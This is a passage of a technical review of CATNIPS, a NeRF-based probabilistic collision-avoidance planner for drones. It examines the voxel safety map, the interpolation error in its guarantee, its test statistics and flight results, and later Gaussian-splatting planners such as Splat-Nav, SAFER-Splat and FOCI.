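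The robot can also be wrong about where it is. An appendix to the first version dealt with this by averaging over the possible poses:

Pr(N(B) = 0) = ∫ exp(−∫ ρ(x)/(wh) dx) p(pose) d(pose), with the inner integral running over B at each pose

Here p(pose) is the probability density of the robot's pose. For the practical calculation, the appendix treats only the position as uncertain. If a drone has a 4 percent chance of being inside a wall and is otherwise in clear air, its average risk is 4 percent, so it passes a 5 percent limit. For a position error with known bounds, the appendix also offers a stricter method that uses the most dangerous position within those bounds and would reject the drone's position.

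The published version drops the appendix, which matters because a very small movement can be enough to reach V_max. Suppose a drone presses a flat face 10 cm square into matter with a density of 50 per metre. Under the 5,000-particle rule at σ = 95 percent, it reaches the limit after about 0.1 mm. A 1 cm error in its position is a hundred times that distance. The planner's voxel map adds some margin by replacing the robot with a slightly larger shape, but the size of that margin doesn't depend on the uncertainty in the robot's position.

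## The voxel map, the planner and the tests

A planner considers many positions before choosing a path, and integrating the NeRF's density over the robot's body at each one would be slow. CATNIPS does most of this work in advance. It divides the scene into voxels, typically 150 along each side (about 3.4 million in total), and determines whether a robot centred anywhere inside each voxel meets the chance constraint. The resulting map, the Probabilistically Unsafe Robot Region (PURR), labels each voxel free or unsafe. "Unsafe" means only that the calculation could not certify the voxel, so some positions in it may be acceptable.

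### Building the map

The software first reads the NeRF's density at the corners of every voxel. It estimates the density in between by trilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the eight corner values that gives nearer corners more weight. The integral of this estimate over a voxel is the average of the eight corner densities times the voxel's volume. Multiplying the integral by γ/A_aux gives the expected number of auxiliary particles in the voxel. The longer formula in the paper's appendix has a misprint: its first term lacks the coefficient c₁, the constant part of the density, so the printed formula would give the same total for any uniform density.

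Chen and colleagues then replace the robot with the smallest sphere that contains it. They enlarge the sphere to cover everything it could touch with its centre anywhere in one voxel, and round the shape up to whole voxels. For each voxel in the map, the software adds up the expected particle counts over this shape. This is a three-dimensional convolution, which standard machine-learning software performs quickly. Because density is never negative, the sum is at least as large as the interpolated count inside the robot's actual body, whatever its orientation. The software uses the sum in the Poisson formula to calculate the probability of staying within V_max, and marks the voxel unsafe if that probability is below σ.

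The enlargement makes the map conservative. A sphere with a radius of three voxels nearly doubles in volume, even before the rounding. With a radius of ten voxels it grows by only 24 percent, so a finer grid wastes less free space. The sphere also wastes space around the robot, especially a flat one, and a finer grid does not reduce that waste. A drone that the group flew in later work measures 29 by 20 by 10 cm, and the smallest sphere around a box with those dimensions has more than four times its volume. The planner would keep such a drone out of low gaps that it could easily fly through. However, using a sphere lets the drone turn freely, for example to point its camera, and means the map needs three dimensions instead of six.

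### Theorem 1 and the interpolation error

According to Theorem 1 in the published paper, a robot outside the PURR is guaranteed to be probabilistically safe. Most of the proof is the argument above that a larger region contains at least as much density. The remaining difficulty is that the map uses interpolated density, which can be lower between the corners than the NeRF's density.

To account for this error, Chen and colleagues introduce a collision offset factor, α. At every position and orientation, the probability of safety computed from the NeRF's own density must be at least the map's figure plus α. A voxel counts as free if the map's figure is at least σ − α. If the map overstates safety by at most 2 percentage points anywhere, α is −0.02, and a user who wants a 95 percent probability of safety must require the map's figure to be at least 97 percent.

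The theorem therefore holds if α is known, but Chen and colleagues set it to zero instead of computing it. They argue that the interpolation error is much smaller than the margin from the enlarged robot, and that their tests stayed safe on both coarse and fine grids. They also say that the integral is exact for NeRFs that store their values on a voxel grid, which is true if the NeRF interpolates density directly and the two grids match. But some of the fast NeRFs they cite pass the interpolated values through a small neural network, as they note, so the density between corners may not equal the interpolation of the corner densities.

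The margin argument is reasonable for walls and other large surfaces but weaker for thin objects. In a scene 2 m wide, a grid of 150 voxels per side has voxels about 13 mm wide. A cable 5 mm thick could run through a row of them without touching a corner. If the density at every corner is zero, the cable is missing from the map, and enlarging the robot doesn't help because the extra voxels it covers also have zero density.

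Computing α would reveal such a case but would not fix the map. Because α is a single number for the whole scene, one missed cable could push it close to −1. The required probability would then be almost 2, so the theorem could not certify any position. A separate bound for each voxel would be more useful because it would rule out only the area near the cable.

### From the map to a flight path

The planner starts with an A* search for the shortest route through free voxels, moving only along the three axes. This route has right-angled turns that a drone cannot follow at speed. The planner splits the route into straight runs and grows a box around each, pushing every face outwards until it meets an unsafe voxel. It then discards boxes that largely overlap earlier ones. The remaining boxes form a corridor of free space. Chen and colleagues chose boxes over more general flat-sided shapes because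 the sharp corners of such shapes can cause numerical problems.

Inside each box, the planner places a Bézier curve, a smooth curve whose shape depends on a few control points. CATNIPS uses nine per curve, s₀ to s₈:

p(t) = Σ C(8, k) (1 − t)^(8−k) t^k s_k, summed over k from 0 to 8

Here t runs from 0 to 1 along the curve, and C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 8. For any t, the control points' weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so every point on the curve is a weighted average of the control points. A box contains every weighted average of points inside it, so if all nine control points lie in the box, the whole curve does too. The planner therefore does not need to check sample points along the curve.

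The planner chooses the control points by minimizing the sum of two quantities. The first is the squared snap (the fourth derivative of position), a measure of control effort for a quadrotor. The second is the sum of squared distances between neighbouring control points, which pulls the curve tight. Chen and colleagues call the objective a "rubber-band loss" on their project page. The curves must also start and end in the right places and join smoothly. Because the objective is quadratic and all the constraints are linear, standard solvers can solve this as a quadratic program in a fraction of a second. A final step converts the curve into a timed path that the drone can fly.

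The objective doesn't reward clearance, so the planned curve may run along the edge of the certified space. This makes two assumptions important. The scene must stay as it was when the cameras recorded it, because a person who walks in later appears in neither the NeRF nor the map. The drone must also follow the curve accurately, because the guarantee covers only positions on the curve, and a gust could push the drone off it.

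### Tests in three scenes

Chen and colleagues tested the planner in a simulated model of Stonehenge and in two real places, Statues and Flightroom, which they filmed with a phone. In each scene they planned paths between 100 pairs of start and goal points on a circle around the scene, with random changes in height. They used σ values of 95 and 99 percent and V_max values of 5·10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ in scaled units. These V_max values are about 13, 3 and 0.3 percent of the robot's volume in Stonehenge, and about 4, 0.8 and 0.08 percent in the real scenes. They also used grids of 100, 150 and 200 voxels per side, which makes 54 settings across the three scenes.

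For each path, CATNIPS reports the robot's smallest distance to a reference mesh of the scene, its largest overlap with the mesh, and how much longer the path was than a straight line. In every setting, the share of path points with an overlap below V_max exceeded σ, and in some settings no point went over V_max. The share of paths that never went over V_max was also usually about σ or higher, although the method gives no guarantee for whole paths. These figures count some contact as safe, including a drone with a tenth of its body inside a stone at the loosest setting in Stonehenge.

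CATNIPS clearly outperformed NeRF-Nav, the group's earlier planner, which treats density as a penalty. NeRF-Nav's worst paths went deeper into obstacles than CATNIPS's at all three penalty weights (10², 10³ and 10⁴), and its paths were the longest. Raising the weight made NeRF-Nav's paths safer on average, but the highest weight tended to cause numerical problems.

A simpler method did much better. Chen and colleagues ran their own planner on a map that marked a voxel as occupied if its density exceeded a cutoff. They chose the cutoffs to match CATNIPS in Stonehenge, where they had the true mesh, and reused them in the real scenes. A cutoff of 10⁴ gave reasonably safe paths in Stonehenge but unsafe ones in both real scenes, which supports their argument that a cutoff tuned in one scene may fail in another.

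Chen and colleagues say that, in their experience, people typically use cutoffs like these to extract meshes from NeRFs. But the paper does not single out any similar failure at 100, the most cautious cutoff tested. With small auxiliary particles, CATNIPS comes close to setting a fixed limit on the total density over the robot's body. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of adding up density and setting the limit as a volume more than the benefit of calculating probabilities.

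### What the safety percentages measure

The guarantee applies to one robot position in a random scene, but the tests count many positions in three fixed scenes. A path with 96 points in open air and 4 inside a wall would pass such a test at the 95 percent level, even if the calculation were completely wrong about the wall.

Most points on any sensible path are in open air, so a share close to 100 percent is unsurprising. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their robot collides less often than the constraint allows, and they attribute this to the cautious steps in building the map. This is good evidence that the map is conservative in these scenes, but it does not support their description of the PURR as "precisely calibrated". If it were calibrated, about one in ten positions with a computed safety of 90 percent would have too much overlap. Testing this would require positions near the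 limit in many different scenes.

The reference meshes for two of the test scenes may also be unreliable. Chen and colleagues had a true mesh for Stonehenge because they rendered the scene from a computer model, but they do not say where the "ground-truth" meshes for Statues and Flightroom came from. In later work on scenes with the same names, they wrote that the real scenes had no ground-truth mesh and that COLMAP recovered poor geometry from the images. If the meshes in the CATNIPS tests came from the same photographs as the NeRF, both could easily be missing the same obstacle. The Stonehenge results are therefore the strongest evidence of safety, although they come from clean synthetic images.

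### Drone flights and computing time

In real flights, a crash can be seen directly, without a reference mesh. Chen and colleagues flew a drone through Flightroom along ten paths planned in advance, each lasting about 20 seconds. They then repeated two of the start and goal pairs with the planner recomputing the path during flight. None of the twelve flights ended in a collision. On one, the measured distance to the scene fell almost to zero, which they attribute to measuring from a box around the drone instead of its actual body. The flights show that the whole system works on hardware, but twelve are too few to establish a collision rate. Even if each flight had a 20 percent chance of a collision, all twelve would be clear about 7 percent of the time.

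The table gives the computing times that Chen and colleagues measured on a laptop with an RTX 4060 graphics processor.

| Step | CATNIPS | NeRF-Nav |
|---|---|---|
| Building the voxel map, once per scene | 1.11 s | 1.11 s |
| First gradient descent (1,000 steps), once per scene | not needed | 9.31 s |
| A* search | 0.16 s | 0.16 s |
| Growing the boxes | 0.12 s | not needed |
| Fitting the curve | 0.034 s | not needed |
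| Gradient descent at each replanning (100 steps) | not needed | 0.93 s |

CATNIPS thus replans in about 0.3 seconds. The paper's text gives about 2 seconds for NeRF-Nav, but the times in the table add up to 1.1 seconds, which would make CATNIPS between three and four times as fast. The 0.3 seconds applies only when the map is already built. If the scene changes, the robot must also update the NeRF and take another 1.1 seconds to build a new map.

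### Later planners for Gaussian splats

The group's next planners use Gaussian splatting instead of NeRFs. Chen, Shorinwa and colleagues (2024), in *Splat-Nav*, report that a splat of Stonehenge matched the true surface better than a NeRF did, with an average error of 0.031 against 0.081 in scaled units. A splat also has explicit shapes for a planner to avoid. Splat-Nav cuts each blob off at one standard deviation, treats the resulting ellipsoid as solid, and encloses the robot in an ellipsoid too. Let μ_a and μ_b be the centres of two ellipsoids, and Σ_a and Σ_b the matrices that describe their shapes. The ellipsoids are apart exactly when some s between 0 and 1 makes K(s) greater than 1, where

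K(s) = (μ_b − μ_a)ᵀ [Σ_a/(1 − s) + Σ_b/s]⁻¹ (μ_b − μ_a)

The software searches for the s that gives the largest K. If it stops early, it can raise a false alarm but cannot miss an overlap. The planner then builds a corridor of flat-sided shapes and fits Bézier curves inside it, much as CATNIPS does.

The result is a deterministic guarantee that the robot will not touch any ellipsoid at any point on its path, provided that it follows the path and knows where it is. Unlike the guarantee in CATNIPS, this covers the whole path, but it doesn't estimate the risk that the map is wrong. It also depends on where each blob is cut off. The original splatting software draws each blob out to its 99 percent ellipsoid, which is about 3.4 times as long in every direction as the one Splat-Nav avoids. Chen and colleagues chose the smaller ellipsoid because it matched the depths in rendered images, and they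 leave its calibration to future work. In the CATNIPS paper, the group had criticised density cutoffs as arbitrary, but it accepted a similar choice here in exchange for simpler geometry.

Splat-Nav's hardware tests were much larger. The paper's flight count is 126 in the abstract and 124 in the main text, including 120 flights in the main trial, one of which ended in a collision. The drone was estimating its position from its camera, and the estimate failed when the camera faced a part of the scene that the training images had barely covered. A better collision probability would not have prevented this crash, because CATNIPS also assumes that the robot's position is exact. The simulations compared Splat-Nav with NeRF-Nav and several other planners but not with CATNIPS, so they do not show whether dropping the collision probability made planning safer.

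*A Control Barrier Function for Safe Navigation with Online Gaussian Splatting Maps* (Chen, Swann and colleagues, 2024) describes SAFER-Splat, which corrects a pilot's commands instead of planning a route. For each ellipsoid in the map, it computes a safety value h, the squared distance from the robot's centre to the ellipsoid minus (r + ε)², where r is the robot's radius and ε a chosen buffer. It then finds the acceleration closest to the pilot's command that keeps h from falling below zero. The paper proves that such an acceleration always exists if the robot starts in a safe position and carries out commanded accelerations exactly, so the robot stays safe with respect to the map.

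After a warm-up of 5 to 30 seconds, SAFER-Splat ran 15 times a second while the drone was still building its map. In three real settings, an operator repeatedly tried to crash the drone and failed. In two of those settings, the drone broke the safety limit by 1 to 4 mm, which Chen and colleagues attribute to small errors in following the corrected commands. The user sets the buffer by judgement, and it has to cover errors in both the map and the drone's position.

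*FOCI*, from a different group, addresses the space wasted by enclosing the robot in a sphere. It represents both the robot and the scene as sets of Gaussians, and measures collision by multiplying the two densities and integrating over space. The result depends on which way the robot faces, so the planner can turn a long robot to fit through a narrow gap. In the 2025 version of *FOCI*, a four-legged robot represented by three Gaussians did this in simulation and on hardware. Planning took about 0.7 seconds in a corridor of 24,000 Gaussians and 2.3 seconds in a machine hall of 243,000.

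The 2026 version of *FOCI* extends the method to robot arms and moving obstacles. Its table of planners that account for orientation covers only methods for Gaussian splats and omits CATNIPS. Its criticism of treating robots as spheres still applies to the PURR, but not to the collision formula in CATNIPS, which works for a body of any shape and orientation. *FOCI* also drops the chance constraint. Its overlap measure has no natural scale for setting a limit, so the planner penalizes overlap, as NeRF-Nav did with density.
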